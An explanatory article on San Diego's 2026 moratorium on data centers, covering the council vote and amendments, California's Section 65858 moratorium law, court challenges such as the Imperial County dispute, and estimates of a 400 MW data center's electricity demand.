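The region's existing data centers can presumably keep running, since a halt on new permits doesn't close a business that already has them. It's less clear whether they can expand. San Francisco allows repairs and maintenance that don't increase a data center's size or capacity. An operator in San Diego who wants to replace a cooling system or add a backup generator needs to know whether the city allows the same work. Waiting 45 days for an answer may do little harm, but the question would matter more if the halt were extended for a long time.

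### The case for urgency

A new city ordinance normally takes at least a month to come into force. An urgency ordinance takes effect at once, but the council can use one for a moratorium only if it finds an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. KPBS did not report the wording of San Diego's findings, but they probably cover the concerns Gloria raised. He said data centers could place heavy demands on the city's water supply, electricity grid and limited land, affecting utility bills and housing. In his KPBS interview, he also cited noise and the sight of a large data center beside people's homes.

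Those are reasons to have rules for data centers. The reason to hurry was that the existing code might require the city to approve a data center before it had such rules. That argument would be stronger if someone had applied, but nobody had, and both Gloria and Elo-Rivera seemed to be preparing for a future application. Gloria said he wanted rules in place "before they show up in our permit office." At the City Hall protest the week before, Elo-Rivera talked about acting before "a threat that we can see coming" reached the city. Gilroy had at least received a pre-application from Amazon, while the one proposal that San Diego officials kept mentioning was for land outside their control.

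San Diego had more to lose by waiting than San Francisco did, because it had no data center controls. San Francisco already required a conditional use authorization for data centers, so officials could examine each project and refuse it. Its Board of Supervisors adopted a moratorium anyway, partly because it found that those controls were more than 20 years old and needed revision.

### The vote on 27 October

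The council approved the moratorium unanimously on Tuesday, 27 October, a week before the November election. KPBS, ABC 10 News and KOGO had reported that it would go to the council on Monday. State law requires a four-fifths vote for this kind of moratorium, so at least eight of the council's nine members had to agree.

Dozens of people spoke at the meeting, and nearly all of them opposed data centers in the city, though people who go to a council meeting to speak about data centers are not a random sample of San Diegans. KPBS reported that many of the speakers were young, and that one dressed as Elmo from *Sesame Street* and another as Lord Farquaad, the villain of *Shrek*.

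Council President Joe LaCava said the speakers had been "clear, unambiguous and passionate" about why data centers "don't belong in San Diego." He was describing their views but did not distance himself from them. Councilmember Raul Campillo said the costs "dramatically outweigh any benefits in the current environment," which leaves room for a different conclusion if, for example, the city could make a data center pay for its own effects.

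Councilmember Stephen Whitburn and Council President Pro Tem Kent Lee talked mostly about housing. Whitburn said San Diego needed "more affordable housing, not more computer servers," and that federal ownership of the NAVWAR site should not shut residents out of decisions about it. Lee spoke of young people, working families and service members who struggle to pay rent. He wanted NAVWAR to become a residential neighborhood built around public transit.

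The housing argument is strong for NAVWAR, where a data center could replace homes that the developers had planned next to a trolley station. It is weaker for the land that the ordinance covers, because most of San Diego's industrial zones don't allow homes. A data center on an ordinary industrial lot would more likely displace a warehouse or a factory. For those sites, Gloria's concerns about power, water and noise are more relevant.

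Elo-Rivera thought the people who would live with the results should make the decision. He said those people were fighting the hardest and that the future "does not belong to billionaires." He accused Trump of wanting data centers on federal land "so he can dodge communities like ours." Several members said they would keep fighting the NAVWAR project.

### Elo-Rivera's amendments

Before the vote, Elo-Rivera added several amendments. KPBS described them as guidance for the permanent rules, but two are requests that city staff can start work on immediately.

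The first is to notify the council of any proposed data center within seven days. Under by-right approval, council members might otherwise learn about a data center only after staff had issued its permits. The notice gives them time to ask questions or change the rules, but not a vote on the project. It might not have helped with NAVWAR, because a company can ask about power, as Manchester did, long before it submits anything to the city's permit office. KPBS did not report what counts as "proposed."

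The other amendment calls for Gloria's government affairs team to lobby Congress to act. His order already covered this, so the amendment mainly adds the council's support.

The remaining amendments KPBS listed can't affect a project during the moratorium, because the city isn't issuing permits that it could attach conditions to. They will matter when the council amends the land development code, though the council could still weaken or drop them then.

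One requires that residents bear none of the costs of data centers. The city can do only part of this by itself. It runs the water system and sets water rates, but state regulators decide what SDG&E can charge. If the utility had to build new lines or substations for a data center, the regulators would decide how much of the cost other customers paid. San Diego County has backed a state bill, SB 886, according to Supervisor Terra Lawson-Remer's office in *Lawson-Remer Wins County Backing For Plan To Stop Big Tech Data Centers*. The bill called for a special rate structure that would recover those costs from large data center operators.

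Another amendment calls for project labor agreements, in which a builder and the construction unions settle pay and working conditions before work starts. KPBS described it as requiring data center developers to use union labor. In a 1993 case about the cleanup of Boston Harbor, the Supreme Court allowed a public agency to require such an agreement for a project it was paying for. Federal labor law gives a city less freedom to impose one on a private company as a condition of a permit, so San Diego may have to encourage these agreements instead, perhaps by offering developers something in return.

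The clean energy amendment would allow data centers to use only clean, renewable power. A data center on the grid can't choose which power plant its electricity comes from, so its operator would probably have to buy enough renewable power to match its use. Diesel backup generators are a harder problem, because a strict reading of "only" would forbid them. Batteries could replace them during short outages.

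Elo-Rivera also wants a minimum distance between data centers and schools, parks and child care centers. KPBS did not report the distance or mention homes among the protected places, though it said there were other amendments. Gloria had raised the problem of data centers beside residential areas that morning.

### Rules for data centers or a ban

Council members could vote for a pause without deciding whether San Diego should ever have a large data center. KPBS reported that the city would work out how to proceed with data centers in the future, "if at all."

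Gloria told KPBS that he would like to permit data centers "where they belong," under rules that would let a developer who met certain standards build in one location but not in another. When the interviewer asked whether San Diegans had much appetite for data centers anywhere, he said that, judging from the rest of the country, "The answer is no." But he expected companies to propose them anyway, so he wanted the city to be able to refuse the ones in the wrong places.

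That is a good argument for changing the code, but it doesn't show that the new code should allow data centers. A ban in every zone would also let the city reject them, and would be closer to what most speakers wanted. Gloria's case for allowing some data centers has to rest on their benefits. He mentioned innovation, investment and jobs in his statement after the vote, but the speakers did not seem persuaded that San Diego would benefit much.

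Elo-Rivera has been one of the strongest opponents of data centers, but his amendments are more consistent with Gloria's approach than with a ban. Requiring union labor or renewable power would serve no purpose if data centers could not be built. Lee also spoke of using "the extent of our land use authority" to regulate data centers.

Strict enough conditions could still effectively ban data centers. If they had to be at least a few hundred feet from schools, parks and child care centers, some of San Diego's industrial land would probably remain available, but a one-mile requirement would leave very little because so much of the city is already built up.

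## How California's emergency moratorium law works

San Diego's moratorium will expire around 11 December 2026 unless the council extends it. The limit comes from Section 65858 of California's Government Code, which lets local governments halt a type of development while they work on new rules for it. KPBS's report on the vote did not name the statute, but it described a 45-day pause that the council could extend for nearly two years, which matches the statute's terms.

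### What a council has to find

Section 65858, which FindLaw reproduces in full, gives the power to the legislative body of a county, a city, or a combined city and county such as San Francisco. San Diego is a charter city, meaning it runs its own affairs under a local constitution approved by its voters. Much of California's zoning law does not apply to charter cities unless the state legislature provides otherwise. Section 65858 expressly includes them, so San Diego can use it but must stay within its limits.

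Normally a council can't change its zoning at a single meeting. In Moreno Valley, east of Riverside, some residents wanted the council to ban data centers immediately. City Attorney Steven Quintanilla told the council that a permanent ban "has to go through the planning commission," KVCR News reported. Section 65858 lets a council skip the usual steps to adopt a temporary measure, called an interim ordinance.

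The ordinance can prohibit only uses that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal that the city is considering, studying or "intends to study within a reasonable time." San Diego should easily meet this requirement because it already plans to amend its land development code in 2027. It doesn't need to have drafted the new rules.

The council must also make two findings, which is harder. One is that the public faces a "current and immediate threat" to its health, safety or welfare. The other is that approving more permits would bring the threat about. The statute covers use permits, variances, subdivisions and building permits. Covering building permits matters in San Diego, where a by-right data center might need little more than one.

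An ordinance without the required findings is invalid as a matter of law, the California Attorney General (2023) warned in a letter about urgency ordinances and housing. Possible future applications may not be enough of a threat to justify a moratorium. In a 2019 charter school case summarized by the law firm Perkins Coie, a state appeals court rejected a moratorium that a city had based on "numerous inquiries and requests."

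Coachella, a desert city southeast of Palm Springs, adopted its own data center moratorium in June 2026. *Urgency Ordinance Establishing a Temporary (45-Day) Moratorium on Data Center Development* (Bogard and Guiboa, 2026) proposed four findings to support it. The first was that the city had no rules for data centers, so a developer could apply under zoning meant for other uses. The others were that data centers could do lasting harm to water supplies, the electrical system and air quality, that nobody had completed an environmental review, and that the city needed time to study the subject.

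The first of those findings is close to Gloria's argument about warehouses. But in Coachella, a developer called Stronghold Power Systems had applied earlier that year to build a data center campus on about 240 acres. The city had rejected the application as incomplete and was discussing a new one with the company, while San Diego had no application for land under its control.

### Eight votes out of nine

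The City of San Diego's *Council Agenda* (2026) lists nine council members, so under the four-fifths rule any two can block a moratorium by voting no. If the rule requires four-fifths of the whole council, as its wording suggests, two absences would also block it.

Oakland's council passed a moratorium 7–0 in October, with one member excused, according to Legal 500. Seven votes was the minimum needed to reach four-fifths of the eight-member council.

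The same threshold applies to every extension. Permanent zoning rules normally need only a simple majority, so San Diego's council could have enough votes to pass permanent rules for data centers but too few to extend the moratorium until those rules were ready.

Section 65858 sets a stricter test for extending a moratorium that blocks projects with at least a third of their floor area in multifamily housing. The council would need substantial evidence that approving more of this housing would cause significant, quantifiable harm under existing written health or safety standards. It would also have to find that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

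This probably won't matter on most of San Diego's industrial land, where zoning doesn't allow homes. But a developer who proposed apartments and a data center as a single project elsewhere in the city might argue that the council had to meet the stricter test before extending the pause.

### How long a moratorium can last

The first period is always 45 days. After that, the timetable depends on how the council adopted the moratorium.

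If the council acted without formal notice, it can extend the moratorium for 10 months and 15 days, and later for one more year. If it gave notice and held a public hearing before the first vote, it can extend the moratorium once, for 22 months and 15 days. Either way, the moratorium can last about two years.

Formal notice usually means an announcement in a local newspaper at least 10 days before the hearing. For a vote on 27 October, San Diego would have had to publish one by 17 October, which was two days after the NAVWAR proposal became public and six days before Gloria signed his order. The city almost certainly did not, so it would need two extensions to reach the two-year limit.

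Other cities have used both lengths. Gilroy's council chose 10 months and 15 days in October, while neighboring Morgan Hill chose about 22 months, according to the Gilroy Dispatch's *City Council extends Gilroy’s moratorium on data centers*. A city that chooses the longer extension avoids a second vote. For that vote, San Diego's council would have to hold another hearing in the autumn of 2027 and again find a current and immediate threat. That finding could be harder to defend if nobody had tried to build a data center in the intervening year.

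Cities also differ on when the extension starts. Gilroy's ends on 3 September 2027, 10 months and 15 days after the council voted for it. Counting from the end of the first 45 days would have given the city until 13 September. Oakland's council also voted before its first period ended, but its moratorium will last until October 2027, a year after it began, according to KTVU's *Oakland extends data center moratorium for one year*. That suggests Oakland added the new period to the end of the old one.

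A first extension in San Diego would end on about 26 October 2027 under Oakland's method, or on 23 October under Gilroy's if the city voted on 8 December 2026.

### San Diego's calendar

The 45 days run from the date of adoption, so if the ordinance took effect later, the pause would normally be shorter but still end on the same day. KPBS described the pause as beginning with the council's vote and did not give a separate effective date.

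An ordinance's adoption date and effective date can differ. San Francisco's ordinance took effect when the mayor signed it, ten days after the supervisors' first vote. Oakland's ordinance needed certification and posting by the city clerk, who filed the certified copy a week after the council vote. Its 45 days still ran from adoption. If San Diego treated Gloria's signature as adoption, its moratorium could end slightly later than 11 December, but relying on the later date would be risky for the city.

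Under the state rule that Public.Law reproduces, an ordinary ordinance takes effect 30 days after final passage. A moratorium passed that way would have been of little use, because it would have started on 26 November with only 15 days left to run.

Counting from 27 October, and adding each extension to the end of the period before it, gives these dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2026 | The council adopts the moratorium |
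| 1 December 2026 | The council's written report is due |
| 11 December 2026 | The first 45 days end |
| 21–25 April 2027 | Staff's preliminary recommendations are due |
| About 26 October 2027 | A first extension would end |
| About 26 October 2028 | A second extension would end, with no more allowed |

The staff's deadline for recommendations falls more than four months after the first period ends, so the plan depends on an extension. One extension might be enough, since it would leave about six months after that deadline for staff to draft the code amendments and for the public, the Planning Commission and the council to consider them. But the amendments would probably not take effect until 30 days after final approval, so the council would have to approve them by about 26 September 2027 to avoid a gap between the moratorium and the new rules. A dispute over where to allow data centers,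 or whether to allow them at all, could easily use up that time.

The council could end the moratorium early if it finished its work before the full period was up. Bogard and Guiboa noted that Monterey Park, east of Los Angeles, had extended its moratorium to January 2027, but its council adopted a permanent ban in April 2026.

### The December deadline

Ten days before a moratorium or an extension expires, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem that led to the moratorium. In San Diego, the problem is that the land development code has no rules for data centers. The report doesn't have to contain finished rules, so it could, for example, describe the working group's progress and staff's research.

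Coachella's staff planned to present the report and the extension at the same meeting, eleven days before the city's moratorium was due to expire. In San Francisco, the Planning Department had 25 days from enactment to report to the Board of Supervisors. San Diego could extend its moratorium at a council meeting on 8 December, the last Tuesday before the deadline, but the report would be due a week earlier.

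By 5 December there was no public sign that San Diego's council had issued its report or voted on an extension. The statute sets no penalty for a late report and does not end the moratorium if the report is missing, but someone challenging the moratorium in court could cite the omission.

The notice for the extension hearing is more important, because Section 65858 requires notice and a public hearing before any extension, even when the council adopted the original moratorium without them. The city had to publish the notice by 28 November, the Saturday after Thanksgiving, for a hearing on 8 December, and by 1 December for a hearing on 11 December. So by 5 December San Diego had either published the notice or missed its chance to extend the moratorium properly before it expired.

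An extension still looked likely, because the mayor and all the council members had supported a plan that depended on one. The council could also narrow the moratorium when it voted on the extension. Coachella's staff gave their council the option of exempting small data centers, such as those under 5 MW or 10,000 square feet, if the findings justified treating them differently.

### If the moratorium lapses

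If the moratorium ended before San Diego had new rules, the old ones would apply again, including by-right approval. In July, Coachella's council had to decide whether to let its own ban lapse, which would allow new data center applications while staff were still working on permanent rules (Bluto, 2026).

SB 887, the state law requiring environmental review, doesn't take effect until January 2027. If the moratorium lapsed on 11 December, neither it nor the new law would be in force for about three weeks. A large campus would be very unlikely to get all its permits in that time, but a small data center in an existing building might have a better chance.

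The council could not avoid the two-year limit by repeatedly adopting new 45-day moratoriums to address the same problem. Under Section 65858, any later moratorium covering all or part of the same property ends when the first one does, including any extensions. Since San Diego's moratorium is citywide, this applies to every lot the city regulates. The council could still adopt permanent rules through the usual process, but that would take longer.

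An exception applies if a new moratorium responds to an event or set of circumstances "different from" the one behind the first. San Diego might argue that a formal application for a 100 MW data center was a new event, since nobody had applied before. The developer could reply that the first moratorium was meant to prevent exactly that kind of application.

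## Legal challenges to data center moratoriums

A developer challenging a data center moratorium in California will probably first argue that it fails the requirement of a "current and immediate threat." An immediate threat is hard to show when nobody has applied to build a data center. San Diego had no application for land it controls when it adopted its moratorium, so the moratorium is open to this objection. As of early December, there was no public sign of a lawsuit.

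In October 2026, the city council of South El Monte, a small city east of Los Angeles, was considering 45-day moratoriums on data centers and battery storage. Cherie Cabral, speaking for the Western Steel Council and the California Construction Labor Management Trust, told the council that a moratorium would be illegal because data centers posed no clear and present danger, according to Streetsblog LA. Apparently quoting the city's own reasons, she said a data center "can create a constant hum that could be audible," but that the law required a finding that the use *would* result in a threat.

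Nobody was developing a data center in South El Monte at the time, but some residents worried about what might replace a recently rejected warehouse project. One of them, Amy Smith, said the danger was "no longer hypothetical" because a battery storage unit had exploded a few weeks earlier in La Verne, another city in the region. The explosion was a reason to worry about batteries, but it did not show that South El Monte was about to approve a data center. The council adopted both moratoriums 5–0.

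Cities usually argue that it would be foolish to wait for a developer before acting. Cheylynda Barnard, the councilwoman who proposed Moreno Valley's moratorium, told KVCR News that the time to act "is not when a developer shows up and asks to have one." This is good advice for planning zoning but a weaker defense of an emergency law, because a city with no applicant may have time to change its zoning the ordinary way.

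### Whether inquiries are enough

The 2019 charter school case, the leading one on this point, arose in Huntington Park, a Los Angeles County city with about 59,000 people on 3.1 square miles. In 2016 it had 20 schools, six of them charter schools, and traffic was bad enough that police and school representatives had formed a task force. The council passed a 45-day moratorium on new charter schools and later extended it by 10 months and 15 days. The city's code had no development standards for charter schools, and staff wanted time to consider some. The city planner reported at least five inquiries in the previous year and "several serious sit down discussions," but nobody had applied for a permit.

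An association of charter schools sued and lost in the trial court. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *California Charter Schools Association v. City of Huntington Park* (2019). The judges accepted that the inquiries had taken place but held that inquiries, requests and meetings are not a current and immediate threat. A charter school needed a conditional use permit, which the city could refuse, and had no right to open until it had received the permit and acted on it. The judges reasoned that a moratorium is valid only if approval of a permit is imminent.

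San Diego has even less evidence of harm to cite than Huntington Park did. The only known inquiries concerned Navy land, where San Diego issues no permits, so the city can't argue that its own approvals would cause the harm. At most, the 400 MW proposal shows that developers are interested in San Diego.

The city's by-right rules are a better argument for urgency. San Diego might have to approve a data center that met its standards for warehouses, whereas Huntington Park could have turned down any charter school. Courts have accepted this kind of urgency when an application already existed. In *Crown Motors v. City of Redding* (1991), a case about electronic signs, the city would have had to approve a pending permit within 30 days. San Diego's by-right rules, though, can't require it to approve a data center until somebody applies.

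The council could also have waited to adopt a moratorium until a developer applied, since filing an application doesn't normally give a developer a right to build. The seven-day notice that Elo-Rivera added would give the council a chance to react to most large projects. The notice might come too late for a small data center in an existing building, which could conceivably get its permit before the council met.

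If San Diego still had no data center applications, a judge following the Huntington Park decision could well strike down its moratorium. The decision binds trial courts throughout the state, although the appeals court for San Diego could disagree with it. A challenger wouldn't necessarily need to have applied for a permit, because the plaintiff in Huntington Park was an association. The appeals court ruled even though the moratorium in that case had expired, because disputes over short-lived laws would otherwise rarely reach appeals courts.

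### Whether a city can stop processing applications

A moratorium can also fail because it stops too much. In 1997 Concorde Development applied to build 356 homes in San Juan Capistrano, in Orange County. Concorde said neighbors pressed the council to find a way to stop the project or face the consequences at the next election. The city denied this. In June 1998 the council told its planners to suspend the formal processing of applications for certain large vacant lots while it updated its general plan. It exempted so many other projects that, according to Concorde, the suspension affected no active project but its own.

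In *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court* (1999), Presiding Justice Sills held that Section 65858 does not let a council stop staff from reviewing applications, because other state laws set the procedure for that. The statute only lets a council prohibit a use of land, such as housing or a factory. Sills also saw no immediate threat in the review itself, since an application "merely starts the wheels rolling" and the city could still reject it after the review.

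Gilroy's data center moratorium looks vulnerable because it bars staff from accepting or processing applications, and San Diego's would be too if it does the same. The city would face less legal risk if it let staff review plans but withheld final permits. If a court found that San Diego had exceeded its authority, it might strike down only the halt on processing and leave the ban on approvals in place, since the order in the San Juan Capistrano case was limited to processing.

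San Diego could try to distinguish that case. San Juan Capistrano is a general law city, which has only the powers that state law gives it, and Sills read those powers narrowly. San Diego is a charter city and has broader authority. Sills also relied on the city's power to refuse an application, which San Diego may not have when a permit is by-right. But he based his decision mainly on the wording of Section 65858, which is the same for both cities.

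Shelving an application can also cause a city to miss a deadline under the state's Permit Streamlining Act, which limits how long cities can take to decide on many development projects. In *Selinger v. City Council* (1989), an appeals court held that a moratorium had not paused the one-year deadline for the application at issue.

### How closely judges check a city's reasons

Judges rarely second-guess a council about how harmful a project would be. Sutter County, north of Sacramento, benefited from this deference after its supervisors planned four new towns for 140,000 people on 25,000 acres of farmland. The county had about 65,000 residents. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and two of the supervisors who had supported the plan lost their seats.

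Before leaving office, the old board approved 19 development agreements, contracts that generally protect a developer from later changes in the rules. It approved the last one on the morning of its final day, 4 January 1993. The first agreements were due to take effect on 7 January. On 6 January, the new board passed an interim ordinance under Section 65858 and a second kind of urgency ordinance to stop the agreements, and in February it repealed them with a regular ordinance.

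One of the developers sued, and Justice Davis upheld the interim ordinance in *216 Sutter Bay Associates v. County of Sutter* (1997). The new board had found that the agreements could radically change life in the county before residents could vote, and could severely limit the board's future power over land use. When residents voted that June, about 64% opposed the plan. Davis held that if the facts a council recites could reasonably amount to an urgency, judges will not examine whether they are true.

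San Diego could use this ruling to defend its concerns about electricity, water and noise. A developer could not overturn the moratorium just by hiring an expert who thought the city had exaggerated the risks. The ruling would be less helpful on timing, because Sutter County acted one day before the first agreements took effect and San Diego had no such deadline.

Davis also did not object to the series of ordinances. The two urgency measures kept the agreements from taking effect until the regular, permanent ordinance could repeal them. San Diego plans the same sequence, but Sutter County passed its permanent ordinance within a month, so the case gives little support to a city that wants to keep renewing an emergency measure while it decides what to do.

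### The Imperial County dispute

Imperial County has already lost one moratorium in court. The case arose from a proposed 950,000-square-foot data center next to Victoria Ranch, a neighborhood in the city of Imperial, according to KPBS's *Judge preparing to halt massive Imperial County data center, order environmental review* (2026). The developer is Sebastian Rucci, a lawyer from Huntington Beach. KPBS, which has done much of the reporting on the dispute, disclosed that Rucci's company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, is also suing the broadcaster for defamation (KPBS, 2026).

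*Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* (Rucci, 2026) describes a 330 MW data center on 75 acres outside city limits, where the county decides what can be built. The county added data centers to its list of permitted industrial uses in 2017, and its planners confirmed in a September 2025 letter that this one was allowed. Rucci therefore had a firmer claim to build by right than a developer would have in San Diego, where the code does not mention data centers.

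The city of Imperial sued in December 2025 to require an environmental review. The county supervisors nevertheless voted 4–1 in April 2026 to merge the lots for the project. After months of protests, they unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium on 16 June. They also created a 19-member committee to recommend rules by January 2027. Rucci told inewsource (2026) that the vote "sends a very bad signal" and promised to file suit in the morning. In July, with the lawsuit under way, the supervisors extended the moratorium by 10 months and 15 days.

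Rucci argued that the county had found only "concerns" and "potential harms," not an emergency. He also accused it of singling out his project. County rules allowed more than 200 other industrial uses, including chemical plants, right up to the property line, while he had set his building back 191 feet from the nearest homes and planned a 20-foot sound barrier. He said his was the only data center application in the county, but the county later reported several others.

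On 21 August, Judge Jeffrey Jones sided with Rucci in the Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026), finding two faults in the June ordinance. The county had found that permits "may result" in projects that conflicted with its future rules, but the law requires a finding that approvals *would* result in a threat to the public. The county also had not identified a particular threat, saying only that it was aware of concerns about data centers near homes and schools.

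The July extension fixed part of this problem. In it, the county said that several by-right applications were pending and that staff would otherwise issue the permits. Jones accepted that approvals were imminent. But the county still referred only to "concerns" and "potential harms," and he found that a conflict with rules it hadn't written yet was not enough. He wrote that if the county had stated facts showing how the approvals would endanger the public, he would not have reweighed them. He did not rule on whether the county had to keep processing applications or had unfairly targeted Rucci.

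San Diego has roughly the opposite problem. Its officials have named specific concerns, but no permit is pending. Jones considered the extension separately from the original moratorium, so San Diego's council could also improve its findings when it votes on an extension, by describing the harm and explaining how approving a data center would cause it. Better findings would not resolve the lack of a pending application.

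The court's order became final in September. Dodd (2026) reported in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* that the county was already working on a replacement. On 6 October the supervisors repealed both ordinances, according to El Imparcial's *Tribunal ordena al Condado Imperial retirar moratoria para centros de datos* (2026). They unanimously adopted a new moratorium the same day.

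This time the county called data centers a threat to its water supply and local energy production. KPBS's *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers* (2026) reported that staff cited other applications near Brawley, new federal guidelines for the Colorado River and a ruling in the separate environmental case. These reasons are much more specific than the first set. Rucci could still invoke Section 65858's limit on repeat moratoriums, and the county could answer that the first moratorium was never valid or that circumstances had changed.

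The new moratorium would have expired around 20 November without an extension, and it is unclear whether the supervisors extended it. Two supervisors want voters to decide whether to ban data centers on county land. A special election would cost about $500,000, so the county might wait for the 2028 primary.

### The environmental case

The city of Imperial and the Sierra Club had more lasting success challenging the lot merger. Judge Brooks Anderholt ruled on 9 September that the county should have reviewed the entire project under CEQA before merging the lots. The plans included a large battery system, natural gas generators and a substation, all beside a residential neighborhood. A lawyer for the city said the county would essentially have to restart the approval process, according to KPBS's *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, order environmental review* (2026).

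The ruling could mean that a by-right project in San Diego still needs environmental review. A large campus often needs approval to combine lots or close a street, and one such approval might bring the whole project under CEQA. That review would slow the project even if the moratorium had lapsed.

Rucci said he would ask for a new trial and appeal if the judge refused. He also said his company was looking at sites farther from homes. As of early December, no decision on his request had been publicly reported, so the ruling appeared to be delaying the project whether or not the second moratorium was still in force.

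Rucci's company has filed several other lawsuits. In one, it accuses officials in the city of Imperial of civil rights violations, conspiracy and retaliation, according to KYMA's *Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, LLC files lawsuit against City of Imperial*. In another, it seeks water from the Colorado River, which Rucci had said for months the project would not use, according to KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit* (2026). He also sued on behalf of several residents over a proposed ballot measure to ban data centers. Supporters withdrew the measure because they couldn't afford the legal fight.

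### When a developer gains a right to build

A developer with a "vested right" can finish a project even if the city later changes its rules. In California, a developer normally acquires this right by getting a valid building permit, then doing substantial work and spending substantial money in good faith reliance on it. In *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), the state supreme court held that Avco had to comply with a new coastal law because it had no building permits for the homes it planned in Orange County, even though it had spent more than $2 million preparing the land.

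Even a permit may not protect a project from a later moratorium if construction has barely started. In *Miller v. Board of Public Works* (1925), the California Supreme Court let Los Angeles revoke a permit for a four-family building after the city adopted a temporary ban.

A developer would not gain protection from the moratorium by buying an industrial lot in San Diego because data centers seem to be allowed there, or by spending months in talks with city staff. A company that already had its permits and was well into construction would have a strong case for being allowed to finish. A developer can also get protection earlier through a development agreement, like the ones in Sutter County, but the city has to agree to it.

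Rucci told inewsource before the June vote that the county could not "retroactively stop projects that have already been approved." County counsel Geoffrey Holbrook replied at the hearing that, to his knowledge, no pending application had vested rights. Holbrook was probably right under *Avco*, because Rucci had an approved lot merger and a letter saying his use was permitted but was still waiting for permits to build. Jones's decision did not settle whether Rucci had vested rights.

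Developers may have more success challenging moratoriums in other states. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county issued a zoning permit describing the project as a use permitted by right. The company argues that state law gives it vested rights that the county's moratorium can't remove, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

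### Whether a moratorium takes property

Developers can also seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a government generally has to pay if a regulation permanently deprives an owner of all economically beneficial use of the land.

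In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a temporary building ban does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. The agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners, many of whom had bought lots for future homes, argued that they were owed compensation because they had lost all use of their property during that time. The Court considered the land's value over its whole life, including the years after the ban, when owners would regain the use of it.

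A temporary moratorium can be a taking, but the owner has to prove it under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Judges consider how much money the owner lost, whether the rule interfered with the reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority said a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism but would not automatically be unlawful.

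San Diego's moratorium would be hard to challenge as a taking. The owner of an industrial lot in San Diego can still build a warehouse or a laboratory, whereas owners at Tahoe could build almost nothing. The 45-day delay is also very short. If the council extended it to the full two years, a developer who had paid extra for a site with good access to power might have a more serious claim, but would still have to show a severe loss.

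A lawsuit can lead a government to drop a moratorium before a judge decides whether the moratorium is a taking. In Texas, a company that planned to spend more than $80 million on land for a data center sued Hill County on 27 May 2026. It sought $100 million in a claim based partly on the loss of its property rights, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The county had rescinded its moratorium by 5 June, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). Texas counties usually have no power to block development, which gave Hill County another good reason to rescind.

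Small California governments have also become cautious. In July, Calipatria, a town in northern Imperial County, considered a data center ban. Councilmember Sylvia Chavez voted no, warning that a sudden, complete ban carried "a high risk of litigation," according to KPBS's *Judge poised to strike down Imperial County's data center moratorium* (2026).

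## What a large data center would demand of San Diego

Gloria and the council justified the moratorium by citing what data centers might do to electricity, water, land and utility bills. San Diego County staff, with the help of consultants and outreach, had examined many of the same concerns in a report dated 14 July 2026, six months after Supervisor Desmond proposed that they study the subject. The report covers only the unincorporated areas, where the county controls building, so it does not assess any site in the city. But the city shares a power grid and a regional water supply with those areas, so the county's figures are a useful check on the mayor's reasons.

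The county calls a data center "large-scale" if it has more than 1,000 servers. This threshold is low because a thousand ordinary servers drawing 500 watts each would use half a megawatt. Findings about data centers near that threshold may not hold for the 400 MW idea, which would be sixteen times the region's present total of about 25 MW.

### More than 300,000 homes

The 400 MW proposal is usually compared to the electricity use of 300,000 homes, a figure KPBS used in its report on the council vote. A data center drawing 400 MW for all 8,760 hours of the year would use about 3.5 million megawatt-hours, or about 11,700 kilowatt-hours for each of those homes.

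Households in San Diego County used an average of 5,729 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2019 and 6,375 in 2020, according to the University of San Diego. At the 2020 rate, a data center drawing 400 MW all year would use as much electricity as about 550,000 homes, nearly half the households in the county.

The lower number probably comes from a national average. The Congressional Research Service estimates that 100 MW can supply about 80,000 American households, according to KPBS's *Imperial Valley utility adopts new pricing rules* (2026). Sacramento's public utility, SMUD, uses a rule of thumb of 1,000 homes per megawatt, as reported in CBS News Sacramento's *SMUD discusses policies for large data centers*. The results vary a good deal:

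| Basis for the comparison | Yearly use per home (kWh) | Homes equal to 400 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Figure in San Diego news reports | 11,700 | 300,000 |
| Congressional Research Service, national | 10,950 | 320,000 |
| SMUD rule of thumb | 8,760 | 400,000 |
| San Diego County average, 2020 | 6,375 | 550,000 |
| San Diego County average, 2019 | 5,729 | 612,000 |

All of these assume that the data center runs at its maximum all year, which is unlikely. Operators ask utilities for enough capacity to cover their busiest hour, often with room to grow. If the data center averaged 218 MW, or 55% of its maximum, it really would use as much electricity as 300,000 San Diego homes. An AI data center would probably average more, since its owner loses money when its expensive chips sit idle. The household figures are also several years old. People stayed home in 2020, and electric cars may have changed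 the average since.

Demand in the busiest hour matters more to the grid than the yearly total. SDG&E's record peak is a little under 5,000 MW, so one 400 MW customer could add about 8% to it. Household demand in the county is highest in late summer, when people run their air conditioners, and a data center's cooling system also works hardest in hot weather. Elmer, the Voice of San Diego reporter, told KPBS that the grid around Old Town probably couldn't support the load without "a ton of upgrades." No one had published an estimate of their cost by early December.

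A data center can ease the strain on the grid by using less power when supply is short. Operators can slow or pause some AI work, such as training a model, without delaying answers to customers. In a trial in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI and its partners cut the power draw of a working AI cluster by 25% for three hours, according to *UC San Diego to Test Innovative Power Technology for AI Data Centers* (Bruch, 2026). A later test in London cut power draw by up to 40%. A 25% cut at a 400 MW data center would free 100 MW, four times what all the region's data centers draw today.

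The San Diego Supercomputer Center plans to test the software and new power equipment locally on 2 MW of AI computing. SDG&E will advise on the project, and the results should help it plan for larger customers, but 2 MW is a two-hundredth of the load that Manchester asked about. A data center owner would also need a reason to accept the interruptions. The Imperial Irrigation District, the public utility serving the Imperial Valley, gave large customers no choice in September, when it adopted rules to cut power first to those needing more than 20 MW.

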